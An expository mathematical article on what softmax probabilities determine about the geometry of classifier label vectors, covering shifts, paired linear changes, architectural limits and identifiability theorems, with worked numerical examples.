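# What softmax probabilities do and do not determine about the geometry of label vectors

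## How a softmax classifier turns label vectors into probabilities

A softmax classifier takes an input and assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list. Most neural networks that sort images into categories end in one, as do large language models, where the input is text and the labels are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next. The classifier stores one vector, a list of numbers, for each label. Researchers often measure the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them to find out which labels a trained model handles in similar ways. However, many different sets of vectors give exactly the same probabilities, so some of the geometry can change without affecting the model's behaviour.

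### The model form

The model consists of two functions, f and g. The function f is the whole network up to its output layer, and it turns an input x into a vector f(x) of d numbers, the input vector. The function g, usually a lookup table, maps each label y to a vector g(y) of d numbers, the label vector. (Papers also call the label vector the unembedding, the class weight vector or the output embedding. In the code of language models, it is a row of a matrix named lm_head.) The score of a label, its logit, is the dot product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results.

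With k labels there are k logits, and they can be any real numbers. Softmax makes probabilities out of them in two steps. It raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to 1:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

Many systems fit this formula, as *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) sets out case by case. In an image classifier, f is everything before the logits, and the label vectors are the columns of the last weight matrix, one per class. In GPT-2 and GPT-3, x is the text so far, y is the next token, f is a transformer (the network architecture that nearly all current language models use), and g looks up the token's vector. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, also fits, as *Compositional Structures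 in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) describes. It uses a second network to compute g(y) from the caption instead of looking it up.

Some networks also add a fixed number, a bias, to each label's logit. Roeder and colleagues include it in the label vector as an extra coordinate and append a constant 1 to the input vector. This doesn't change the probabilities, but anyone who measures angles using the weight matrix alone leaves out that coordinate.

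Language models have far more labels than dimensions. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) lists 201,088 tokens and 2,880 dimensions for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, or about 70 label vectors per dimension. The figures for Google's Gemma-2-2B are 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions.

A language model also has input vectors, which represent the tokens it reads and are easy to confuse with the label vectors. "Tied" models use one matrix for both, while "untied" models learn a separate matrix for each. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's two vectors in several untied models and found them largely orthogonal (close to right angles). Measurements of an untied model's input vectors are therefore no guide to its label vectors.

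### A worked example

For example, suppose the labels a, b and c have label vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (-1,-1), and an input has the input vector (1,2). The logit of a is 1×1 + 2×0 = 1, and the same calculation gives 2 for b and -3 for c.

| Label | Label vector | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.268 |
| b | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.727 |
| c | (-1, -1) | -3 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

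The exponentials add up to 10.157, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probabilities depend on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Doubling the input vector to (2,4) doubles every logit and raises the probability of b from 0.727 to about 0.881.

### Why only differences between label vectors count

Compare the probabilities of two labels a and b on the same input. Both have the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides the first by the second, and what remains is exp(f(x)·g(a)) divided by exp(f(x)·g(b)). Taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of a against b:

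$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot g(a) - f(x)\cdot g(b) = f(x)\cdot (g(a) - g(b))$$

The ratio of two labels' probabilities depends on their label vectors only through the difference between them. In the worked example, g(b) - g(a) is (-1,1), and its dot product with (1,2) is 1. Label b should therefore be e times as probable as a, or about 2.72 times, which agrees with the probabilities 0.727 and 0.268 up to rounding. Label c doesn't affect this ratio. Removing c from the list raises the probabilities of a and b slightly, to 0.269 and 0.731, and b is still e times as probable as a.

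So the differences between label vectors determine the log-odds, and the log-odds determine the probabilities, because k numbers that sum to 1 are fixed by their ratios. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the model by subtracting the vector of one "pivot" label from every label vector. With c as the pivot, the label vectors of the example become (2,1), (1,2) and (0,0). All three logits change, to 4, 5 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 148.4 and 1, and dividing by the total of 204.0 gives the same probabilities as before, 0.268, 0.727 and 0.005.

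The cancellation is specific to softmax, where the label probabilities must sum to 1. A sigmoid classifier, which can tag an input with any number of labels, makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label from that label's logit alone. It has no shared denominator, so adding the same number to every logit changes the output. In *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, Nielsen and Grivas (2026) advise considering which kind of classifier label vectors come from before comparing them.

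### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians call this model multinomial logistic regression. Their input vector is a list of measured quantities (age, income, dose) instead of a network's output, and each category has a vector of coefficients in place of a label vector. The same ambiguity arises, and statistics textbooks resolve it by convention. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that the formula identifies only the difference between each category's coefficients and those of the last category, so it sets the last category's coefficients to zero, making that category the reference. Each remaining coefficient is then the change in the log-odds against the reference category when the corresponding quantity increases by one unit. *Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2023), a paper on the method's large-sample theory, calls using log-odds against a reference class a "classical and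 natural remedy".

In the economics of choice, the logit stands for the utility a person gets from an option. The ambiguity there means that choices show how much better one option is than another, but not how good either is. *Fast Estimation of Multinomial Logit Models* (2014), which documents a software package, calls this an inability to determine absolute utility and notes that choice theorists speak of "normalizing" the model.

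The other common convention makes the coefficients sum to zero across categories. *Binned multinomial logistic regression for integrative cell type annotation* (2021) uses it in a model that sorts cells into types. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use it for neural networks in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, where they assume that the label vectors have mean zero. They can assume this without loss of generality because adding the same vector to every label vector doesn't change the probabilities.

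The worked example satisfies the sum-to-zero convention, and its pivot version satisfies the reference-category convention. Under sum-to-zero, the vectors of a and b are (1,0) and (0,1), which are at right angles. With c as the reference, they are (2,1) and (1,2), about 37 degrees apart. This difference causes no problem in statistics, because a careful user reads the coefficients as contrasts with the reference category and has no reason to measure the angle between two of them. With neural networks, however, it is common to measure the angle between label vectors.

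### Cosine similarity and what people infer from it

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(g(a), g(b)) = \frac{g(a)\cdot g(b)}{\|g(a)\|\,\|g(b)\|}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from -1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. It does not depend on their lengths. In the worked example, it is 0 for a and b, and about -0.71 for a and c.

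Some published work infers from a high cosine between two tokens' label vectors, such as 0.95, that the model treats the tokens alike. Miyashita, for example, uses a singular value decomposition to split a language model's output matrix into directions ordered by strength. He takes the 20 tokens that score highest on each direction and measures their coherence by the average cosine over all pairs. He concedes that cosine is an imperfect measure of meaning for embeddings in general, but thinks it is particularly well suited to the output matrix. Because the logit is itself a dot product, he argues, the cosine between two rows should reflect how far the model treats the two tokens as "contextually interchangeable".

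In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) followed six image classifiers as they trained on a set of small photographs, and computed the cosine between every pair of class weight vectors throughout training. They take the resulting table as a measure of which classes the network represents as similar. This method has the advantage of needing no test images. They also build a table of which classes each network confuses and check how well the two tables agree.

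Miyashita's argument has a gap. His formula for the logit, a product of two lengths and a cosine, uses the angle between the input vector and a label vector, but his score uses the angle between two label vectors. To connect them, it helps to define "treats alike" for a softmax classifier. In the strict sense, a and b are equally probable on every input, which by the log-odds identity requires f(x)·(g(a) - g(b)) to be zero for every x. In the loose sense, this number is always small. The condition holds if g(a) and g(b) are the same vector, in which case their cosine is 1, and this special case probably makes the inference look natural. But the condition concerns the difference between the two vectors, whereas their cosine depends on the position of the origin, which the pivot calculation moved without changing any probability.

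In *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, Nielsen (2026) argues that the cosine between two label vectors carries no information about a softmax model's probabilities, and that nobody should use it to explain them.

### Equivalent models and identifiability

Two models are equivalent if they give every label the same probability on every input, even if their inner workings differ. A property of a model is identifiable if it has the same value in every model equivalent to it, so that knowing the probabilities exactly would be enough to determine that value.

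The textbook definition in statistics is stricter, since it requires that equal probabilities imply equal values for all the parameters. Neural networks fail that test for trivial reasons. Roeder and colleagues give the example of swapping two neurons in a hidden layer along with their connections, which changes the parameters but not the function. It is therefore more useful to ask which particular quantities are identifiable. Log-odds always are, because one can calculate them from the probabilities. It is harder to determine whether lengths, angles and distances among label vectors are identifiable.

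Two equivalent models with different values of a quantity are enough to show that the quantity is not identifiable. The worked example gives such a pair for cosine. The original vectors and the pivot version give the same probabilities for any input vector, not only for (1,2), yet the cosine between a and b is 0 in one and 0.8 in the other. Showing that a quantity is identifiable requires more, because the argument must cover every possible equivalent model.

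The definition includes models that no training run would produce. If cosine is not identifiable, the probabilities do not determine its value, but its values in trained models need not be random, because training may favour some equivalent models over others. The definition also requires exact equality, which independently trained models will almost never satisfy, even with the same training data, as Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out.

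The same problem arose earlier with word embeddings, the vectors that older language software stored for each word. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) compares the changes to these vectors that preserve the training objective with those that preserve cosine similarity. Cosine similarity stays the same when the whole space is rotated or all the vectors are rescaled by a common factor. The training objective can also stay the same under other linear changes, which alter the cosine similarities without affecting the fit to the data. In a softmax classifier, the probabilities stay the same under a shift, which adds the same vector to all the label vectors, and under a paired linear change, which multiplies the input vectors by an invertible matrix and the label vectors by its inverse transpose. Both generally change the cosine similarities.

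## Calculation: changes to the label vectors that leave every probability the same

A change to the label vectors leaves the probabilities on an input the same exactly when it adds the same number to every logit. Adding t to every logit multiplies each exponential and their total by e to the power t, and this factor cancels when the exponentials are divided by the total. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves the converse for language models. If the probabilities are equal, then so are the log-odds, which are the differences between logits. The two sets of logits can therefore differ only by a constant on each input, though the constant can vary from input to input. To test a proposed change on an input, one can calculate the new logits and check whether they have all moved by the same amount.

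### Shifts

Adding a vector v to every label vector turns the logit of label y into

$$f(x)\cdot(g(y)+v) = f(x)\cdot g(y) + f(x)\cdot v$$

The extra term depends on the input but not on the label, so it passes the test. Nielsen gives the full proof as a lemma, while noting that the fact is not new. Here is the shift (3,3) applied to the worked example, where the input vector is (1,2):

| Label | Label vector | Logit | Shifted vector | New logit |
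|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | (4, 3) | 10 |
| b | (0, 1) | 2 | (3, 4) | 11 |
| c | (-1, -1) | -3 | (2, 2) | 6 |

Adding (3,3) to each label vector raises every logit by 9 for the input vector (1,2), since the dot product of (1,2) and (3,3) is 9, so the probabilities are still 0.268, 0.727 and 0.005. For the input vector (1,-1), the rise would be 0. But the cosine between a and b goes from 0 to 0.96, and the cosine between a and c goes from -0.71 to 0.99, because the shift is long compared with the original vectors and all three now point in roughly the same direction. A longer shift brings the cosines closer to 1. With (100,100), the cosine between a and b is 0.99995.

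The shift leaves g(b) - g(a) at (-1,1) and the distance between the two vectors at 1.41. The same v must be added to every label vector, because adding (3,3) to g(a) alone would raise the logit of a by 9 and make label a almost certain.

### Paired linear changes

A paired linear change multiplies the label vectors by an invertible matrix A and the input vectors by its inverse transpose, and in the dot product the two cancel:

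$$(A^{-\top} f(x))\cdot(A\,g(y)) = f(x)^\top A^{-1}A\,g(y) = f(x)\cdot g(y)$$

This change keeps every logit the same, so it would not affect even a classifier that used the logits without softmax. The table below shows several choices of A and one change that fails the test because it leaves the input vector unchanged.

| Change | Vectors of a, b, c | Input vector | Logits | Cosine a, b | Cosine a, c |
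|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1,0), (0,1), (-1,-1) | (1, 2) | 1, 2, -3 | 0 | -0.71 |
| Labels (x,y) to (x+y,y), inputs to match | (1,0), (1,1), (-2,-1) | (1, 1) | 1, 2, -3 | 0.71 | -0.89 |
| Turn both sides by 90 degrees | (0,1), (-1,0), (1,-1) | (-2, 1) | 1, 2, -3 | 0 | -0.71 |
| Turn the label vectors only | (0,1), (-1,0), (1,-1) | (1, 2) | 2, -1, -1 | 0 | -0.71 |
| Double the labels, halve the inputs | (2,0), (0,2), (-2,-2) | (0.5, 1) | 1, 2, -3 | 0 | -0.71 |
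| Triple the labels' first coordinate, divide the inputs' by 3 | (3,0), (0,1), (-3,-1) | (0.33, 2) | 1, 2, -3 | 0 | -0.95 |

In the second row, the label map shears the plane. The matching map for input vectors sends (x, y) to (x, y-x), so (1, 2) becomes (1, 1).

An orthogonal matrix A, such as a rotation or a reflection, preserves all lengths and angles. Its inverse transpose is A itself, so the label vectors and input vectors are transformed in the same way, and both the probabilities and the cosines stay the same. Rotating only the label vectors also preserves every cosine between them, but here it raises the probability of a from 0.268 to 0.909. Two models can therefore have the same lengths and angles among their label vectors and still give very different probabilities, because the probabilities also depend on where the input vectors lie.

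Opposite scaling multiplies all label vectors by a positive number c and all input vectors by 1/c. It preserves cosines but not lengths or distances, and Nielsen uses it to show that the Euclidean distance between two label vectors carries no information about the probabilities either. In the table, the distance between a and b doubles from 1.41 to 2.83. Scaling coordinates by different amounts does change cosines, though not necessarily for every pair. In the last row, the cosine between a and b stays the same because each vector lies along an axis.

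One can choose A to produce a particular outcome. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) proves this for word-embedding models whose likelihood depends only on the dot products between two sets of vectors. If the vectors have K dimensions, one can replace K linearly independent vectors (none of them a combination of the others) with any other K independent vectors and adjust everything else to keep the likelihood the same. The same algebra applies to a softmax classifier. In the worked example, a suitable A can give a and b any cosine strictly between -1 and 1 without a shift. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, one could choose the angles among the vectors of up to 2,304 tokens at once, if those vectors were linearly independent originally.

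The probabilities also stay the same when a shift and a paired linear change are combined, so that g(y) becomes A g(y) + v and f(x) becomes the inverse transpose of A times f(x). Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, checked this numerically. They drew random label vectors for 10 classes in 32 dimensions and 1,000 random input vectors, then compared the probabilities before and after applying 100 different choices of A and v. The largest discrepancy in any probability was 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is about what rounding error produces in double-precision arithmetic. They also prove that no other changes preserve the probabilities if the vectors are diverse enough. The numerical check doesn't test that claim, because the differences between ten label vectors span at most 9 of the 32 dimensions and so don't meet the theorem's conditions.

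Experiments on trained networks confirm the algebra. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, then multiplied its input vectors by an invertible matrix and the classifier's weights by the inverse. Every prediction stayed the same and no logit changed by more than about 0.000015, but the cosine between two images' input vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the average change in cosine was 0.05.

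Cain then varied how unevenly the matrix stretched the space. When it stretched all directions equally, the cosines did not change. When it stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, 37% of the CIFAR-10 images had a different nearest neighbour by cosine, although the predictions were still identical. These cosines are between input vectors. Cain doesn't report the cosines between label vectors, but the label vectors are multiplied by the inverse transpose of the same matrix, which stretches the space just as unevenly.

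### Directions that one side does not use

If the input vectors don't span the whole space, some direction is at right angles to all of them, and moving a label vector along it changes no logit. Unlike a shift, this move can differ between labels.

Suppose the worked example had a third coordinate that is 0 in every input vector. The label vectors could then have any value in that position without changing any logit. If the vectors are (1,0,5) for a and (0,1,5) for b, their cosine is 25/26, or about 0.96. If the vector for b is (0,1,-5) instead, the cosine is about -0.96. The logits are 1 and 2 in both cases.

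Input vectors can also change without affecting the probabilities, and in image classifiers this is normal. The differences among k label vectors span at most k-1 dimensions, so a classifier with 10 classes and 512-dimensional input vectors has at least 503 dimensions in which its input vectors can change without affecting the probabilities. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) derives this freedom from the training objective. It assumes that the true label probabilities follow a softmax of some hidden variables, and proves that an optimal network with enough dimensions computes a linear function of those variables plus a remainder that does not affect the probabilities. The remainder can be any function, including a nonlinear one. *All or None* (2024), which studies what two equivalent next-token predictors must share, first projects the vectors onto the subspaces that affect the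 probabilities, and relates the two models only there.

A language model has many more tokens than dimensions, so the label differences could easily span the space. The input vectors may not span it, and some architectures prevent them from doing so, as in the LayerNorm case below.

### Why input vectors cannot shift freely

Adding a vector b to every input vector can change the probabilities, unlike a shift of the label vectors, because it adds b·g(y) to the logit of label y, and this amount differs between labels. With b = (1,0), the input vector of the worked example becomes (2,2) and the logits become 2, 2 and -4. The probabilities of labels a and b change from 0.268 and 0.727 to just under 0.5 each. The added amount b·g(y) is the same for every input, but the denominator of softmax sums over labels for one input, so an added amount cancels only if all labels share it on that input.

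Biases can make up for the change, because a bias is a fixed number added to a label's logit. In the example, the shift by (1,0) raised the logits by 1, 0 and -1, so biases of -1, 0 and 1 restore them. Lee and Kondor show that, in general, each label's bias must decrease by the dot product of the shift b with that label's vector. They also show that the shift and the bias correction together are a paired linear change. With the biases written as an extra coordinate, the example has input vector (1,2,1) and label vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (-1,-1,0). After the change, the input vector is (2,2,1) and the label vectors are (1,0,-1), (0,1,0) and (-1,-1,1), and the logits are again 1, 2 and -3.

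The label vectors themselves don't change, but an analyst who includes the biases as an extra coordinate would see the cosine between a and c change from -0.71 to -0.82. In a model without biases, the input vectors can shift without changing the probabilities only along directions in which the label vectors don't differ.

### Which changes an architecture can represent

So far we have allowed f to be replaced by any other function. In a real network, the architecture is fixed and only the weights can vary, so a change to the vectors may leave every probability the same even though no setting of the weights produces the new vectors. Another training run could not have produced such a change, because training adjusts only the weights.

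If the last step before the output layer is a plain matrix multiplication, the architecture can represent every paired linear change, because one can multiply that matrix by the inverse transpose of A. If the last step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the architecture cannot represent most of these changes. A matrix that makes some coordinates negative produces input vectors that a ReLU cannot output. Cain avoided such limits by inserting the matrix into the trained model as an extra step, and he says normalisation layers and residual pathways in larger transformers may impose further restrictions.

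#### RMSNorm

Many language models normalise the vector just before the output layer. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which gives every vector the same length, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Adding the same vector to every label vector still leaves the probabilities the same, because it doesn't change the input vectors. A paired linear change generally stretches some input vectors more than others, and the normalisation would undo that. This limits the proofs in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a paper on recovering part of a commercial model's weights from its outputs. Its argument works for any invertible matrix if the model has no normalisation layers, but only for orthogonal matrices if it does.

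Rotating a vector and then dividing it by its length gives the same result as dividing first, because rotation doesn't change the length. *SliceGPT* (2024), which presents a method for shrinking language models, gives this short proof. *KroQuant* (2026) tested the claim on random vectors with 64 coordinates by rotating them, normalising them and rotating them back. With RMSNorm, the result differed from normalising without rotation by at most 0.0000017. With LayerNorm, the older alternative, the difference was as large as 0.92.

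The learned scales allow one more family of changes. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of every label vector by 3 and dividing the first learned scale by 3 (the last row of the table above) changes the cosines between label vectors without requiring any other change to the network. So an RMSNorm model can represent any paired change made by rescaling the coordinates, rotating, and rescaling again. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) describes a transformer whose RMSNorm has a single scale for all coordinates, so rotating its input rotates its output in exactly the same way. If a model ends in such a layer, the only paired changes left are rotations and opposite scaling, neither of which alters a cosine. Shifts would then be the main remaining source of ambiguity.

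Engineers already use these changes on trained models. *QuaRot* (2024) multiplies the learned normalisation scales into the neighbouring weights, then rotates the internal vectors of language models so that the models can run at four-bit precision. *GLF-Q* (2026) does much the same to vision transformers. It applies the inverse rotation to the classification layer and leaves the biases unchanged, so the logits stay the same. The weights next to the last normalisation are the label vectors, and multiplying uneven scales into them changes their cosines, although the rotation that follows does not. Label vectors in the original and converted files could therefore have different cosines, even though the two models are the same apart from rounding.

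#### LayerNorm

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each of them before it rescales. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes it as a centring matrix followed by RMSNorm, a learned scale for each coordinate and a learned offset. The centring removes the vector's component along (1,1,...,1). As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out one direction, so rotating a vector before centring doesn't generally give the same result as rotating it afterwards. The results do match for rotations that leave that direction in place. To allow other rotations, SliceGPT rewrites the whole network with RMSNorm by moving the centring into the neighbouring weights. The rewritten network computes the same function, but the change can't be made within the original LayerNorm architecture.

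Centring also creates an unused direction. If the learned scales are all 1 and the offset is zero, the coordinates of every input vector sum to zero, so adding (5,5,...,5) to a single label's vector changes no logit. Uneven scales change which direction is unused. With a nonzero offset, adding a vector along that direction to a label's vector usually shifts the label's logit by the same amount on every input, so the direction acts as a bias.

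#### Shared token vectors

A tied model uses the same matrix for its input vectors and its label vectors, so adding v to every label vector also adds v to every input vector. If the model adds a learned position vector to each input vector, subtracting v from every position vector cancels the change to the inputs, and the shift still leaves every probability the same. Otherwise the later layers have to compensate, and they may not be able to do so exactly.

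In a tied model, a linear change A to the label vectors also changes the network's input vectors to A g(y), while the vectors entering the output layer have to be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. A transformer carries each token's vector from the first layer to the last in a running sum, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its result. The coordinates are the same at both ends, so the two matrices generally have to be equal, and they are equal only if A is orthogonal. Scaling by reciprocal factors is an exception when a normalisation layer resets the length before the output. Even a rotation may fail if the final RMSNorm has uneven scales, because one would first have to multiply those scales into the label vectors. That requires a separate copy of the matrix, which makes the model untied but leaves its probabilities the same.

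#### Label vectors of length 1

Some classifiers force every label vector to have length 1, which excludes opposite scaling. If the differences between label vectors span the space, it also excludes shifts on their own. If g(y) and g(y) + v both have length 1 for every label y, then the dot product of v with g(y) is the same for every label. So v is at right angles to every difference between label vectors, and because those differences span the space, v must be zero.

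If the label vectors all have length 1 before and after the change, a shift alone can't alter the cosines between them, but a shift combined with a linear change can. For example, three label vectors of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, have pairwise cosines of -0.5. A linear map followed by a shift can carry any triangle onto any other, so it can carry these three onto (1,0), (0,1) and (-1,0), which also have length 1 but have pairwise cosines of 0, 0 and -1. With the matching change to the input vectors, the probabilities stay the same.

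Adding labels reduces this freedom slowly. The combined change can keep all the label vectors at length 1 as long as some ellipsoid other than the unit sphere passes through all of them, and in d dimensions it takes about d(d+3)/2 label vectors to rule that out. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, that is roughly 2.7 million, about ten times its 256,000 tokens. The network must also be able to represent the matching change to its input vectors. If the training loss normalises the input vectors too, and they cover enough directions, essentially only rotations remain possible.

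#### Capped logits

Some language models cap their logits before softmax by replacing each logit z with C tanh(z/C), which always lies between -C and C. Paired linear changes still leave every probability the same, because they don't change any z. Shifts can now change the probabilities, because tanh flattens out and adding the same number to two logits no longer preserves the difference between their capped values.

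With a cap of 10, the logits 1, 2 and -3 of the worked example become 1.00, 1.97 and -2.91, and the probabilities are 0.272, 0.723 and 0.005. After the shift by (3,3), the logits 10, 11 and 6 become 7.62, 8.00 and 5.37, and the probabilities are 0.387, 0.572 and 0.041. The size of this change depends on how large the logits are compared with the cap. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so a small shift under a high cap changes the probabilities very little.

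## Identifiability theorems: what equal probabilities force two models to share

Shifts, paired linear changes, and combinations of the two leave every probability unchanged. Conversely, if two models give the same probabilities, have the same number of dimensions, and have sufficiently varied vectors, then a paired linear change followed by a shift turns one into the other. This holds even if the networks have different architectures and learned in different ways. Roeder and colleagues proved the central part of this converse, building on theorems about nonlinear independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering hidden variables from observed mixtures of them.

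### The proof

Call the first model's functions f and g and the second model's f′ and g′. Both use d dimensions, and both give every label the same probability on every input. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so for any labels a and b and any input x,

$$f'(x)\cdot(g'(a)-g'(b)) = f(x)\cdot(g(a)-g(b))$$

Now choose d pairs of labels. Write the d differences from the first model as the columns of a matrix L, and the differences for the same pairs in the second model as the columns of L′. The d equations then become a single one:

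$$L'^{\top} f'(x) = L^{\top} f(x)$$

If the d differences in the second model are linearly independent, L′ has an inverse, and

$$f'(x) = (L L'^{-1})^{\top} f(x)$$

The list of labels is fixed, so the same d pairs work for every input and the matrix does not depend on x. One matrix therefore carries every input vector of the first model to the matching input vector of the second, however complicated the two networks are. (The paper drops the transpose in the line after this equation, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

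For the label vectors, choose a pivot label y₀ and substitute the new expression for f′(x) into the log-odds equation. Both sides are now dot products with f(x), and they agree for every x. If the input vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the vectors on the two sides must be equal. This gives

$$g'(y)-g'(y_0) = A\,(g(y)-g(y_0)), \qquad A = L'L^{-1}$$

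The matrix for the input vectors is the inverse transpose of A, so this is a paired linear change. Moving the pivot terms to one side gives g′(y) = A g(y) + v, where the shift v is g′(y₀) - A g(y₀).

The worked example shows how to recover A and v. In the first model, the label vectors for a, b and c are (1,0), (0,1) and (-1,-1), and the input vector is (1,2). Suppose an equivalent model has label vectors (4,3), (4,4) and (1,2). With c as the pivot, the differences for a and b are (2,1) and (1,2) in the first model, and (3,1) and (3,2) in the second. The log-odds against c are 4 for a and 5 for b, so the second model's input vector (u,w) must satisfy 3u + w = 4 and 3u + 2w = 5, which gives (1,1). The matrix A must send (2,1) to (3,1) and (1,2) to (3,2), so it sends (x,y) to (x+y,y), which is the shear from the earlier table. A sends c's vector to (-2,-1), and c's vector in the second model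 is (1,2), so the shift v is (3,3).

### The diversity condition

The proof assumes the diversity condition, which requires both the label differences and the input vectors to span all d dimensions. Roeder and colleagues assume that the label differences are linearly independent in both models, but *All or None* shows that only one model needs to satisfy the full condition. If the first model does, L is invertible, so a matrix maps the second model's input vectors to the first model's. Since the first model's input vectors span d dimensions, this matrix must be invertible, and the second model's input vectors must also span d dimensions.

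The condition requires at least d+1 labels, because the differences among k label vectors span at most k-1 dimensions. The worked example has three labels in two dimensions, which is the minimum.

Two models with d+1 labels can give equal probabilities even when no matrix relates their input vectors. *All or None* shows this with three label vectors in two dimensions, (1,0), (1,1) and (1,-1). They lie on a vertical line, so the first coordinate of an input vector adds the same amount to every logit. The paper adds a cosine wave to that coordinate, which bends a straight row of input vectors into a curve without changing any probability.

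Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild. If the label vectors start from random weights, the chance that d+1 of them have dependent differences is zero, and they argue that training updates preserve this. Exact dependence does seem unlikely after training, but if the differences are nearly dependent, L is close to having no inverse, and a tiny discrepancy in the log-odds can correspond to a large one in the vectors.

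Nielsen and colleagues (2025) think the diversity condition is easy to satisfy because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A large vocabulary helps only with the label differences, not with the input vectors. A classifier with 10 classes and 512-dimensional input vectors fails the condition whatever its weights are.

*All or None* requires the input vectors to span the space. Nielsen and colleagues require the differences between input vectors to span it, which is stricter. The stricter condition always fails if a model stores its biases as an extra coordinate, because every input vector has a 1 in that position and every difference therefore has a 0. It also fails for models that end in LayerNorm, because their input vectors lie in a hyperplane. A learned offset usually shifts that hyperplane away from the origin, so the input vectors can still span the space. The proof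 above needs only the weaker condition, so it can cover both kinds of model.

### The shift missing from the original definition

In Roeder and colleagues' Definition 1, two models are linearly equivalent if one matrix relates their input vectors and another relates their label vectors. The definition does not include a shift, so their theorem, as stated, is false for label vectors. Shifting the label vectors in the earlier worked example by (3,3) gives a counterexample. The three original vectors sum to zero, and multiplying them by any matrix keeps the sum at zero, so no matrix can produce the shifted vectors, which sum to (9,9).

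The error is in the paper's Appendix C, which contains the proof for label vectors. It puts a 1 in front of every label vector and, in front of every input vector, minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The dot product of the two extended vectors is then the log-probability itself. With d+1 suitable inputs, the same kind of matrix inversion as before gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\ g'(y)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\ast & \ast\\ v & B\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ g(y)\end{pmatrix}$$

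The lower rows give g′(y) = B g(y) + v, which includes the shift v. The appendix then simplifies the matrix by row operations and deletes the first row and column from both sides of the equation, which discards the shift. The counterexample meets the appendix's conditions, since inputs with the vectors (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) are enough to make the extended matrices invertible. The counterexample does not affect the result for input vectors.

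Later papers avoid the problem by stating the theorem for differences from a pivot label. A shift doesn't change these differences, so only A relates the two models. *All or None* restates the theorem of Roeder and colleagues in this form, and Nielsen and colleagues use it too. Zhou and Klindt instead remove the shift by centring, and note that the rank of the centred matrix equals the number of dimensions that the label differences span. The cosines can still differ between the models after either step, because A remains.

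### Models with unused or different dimensions

Two equivalent models might have 768 and 1,024 dimensions, in which case no invertible matrix can relate their vectors. *All or None* covers both this case and models that fail the diversity condition. It removes the parts of the vectors that never affect the log-odds, then relates the parts that remain.

For example, suppose that every input vector has the form (s,t,0), where s and t vary with the input, and that labels a, b and c have vectors (0,0,0), (1,0,4) and (2,0,-1). The log-odds are s for b against a and 2s for c against a, so the probabilities don't depend on t or on the label vectors' third coordinates. A one-dimensional model with input vector s and label vectors 0, 1 and 2 gives the same probabilities. The cosine between the vectors for b and c is -0.22 in the three-dimensional model and 1 in the one-dimensional model.

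The general method starts with two subspaces, one spanned by the input vectors and the other by the label differences. Projecting the label subspace onto the input subspace gives a subspace M, and projecting the input subspace onto the label subspace gives a subspace N. Only an input vector's projection onto M and a label difference's projection onto N affect the log-odds, which always equal the dot product of these two projections. Here the input vectors occupy the first two coordinates and the label differences occupy the first and third, so M and N are both the first axis.

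M and N always have the same number of dimensions, which *All or None* calls the effective complexity of the model. In the example it is 1. It can be larger than the dimension of the overlap between the two original subspaces. If the label vectors were (0,0,0), (1,0,1) and (2,0,2), their differences would lie on a slanted line that meets the input subspace only at the origin. The log-odds would still be s and 2s, so M would be the first axis, N would be the slanted line, and the effective complexity would still be 1.

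Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps relate their projected input vectors and their projected label differences. Together, the two maps must preserve dot products, as in a paired linear change. *All or None* proves that two models give the same probabilities if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. The proof follows the earlier one but uses pseudo-inverses, which exist even for matrices that have no inverse. If the diversity condition holds and the dimensions are equal, M and N are the whole space and the result reduces to the earlier theorem.

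The effective complexity therefore depends only on the probabilities. It is the rank of the table of log-odds against a pivot label, with a row for each input and a column for each label. In the example, the columns are 0, s and 2s, all multiples of s, so the rank is 1.

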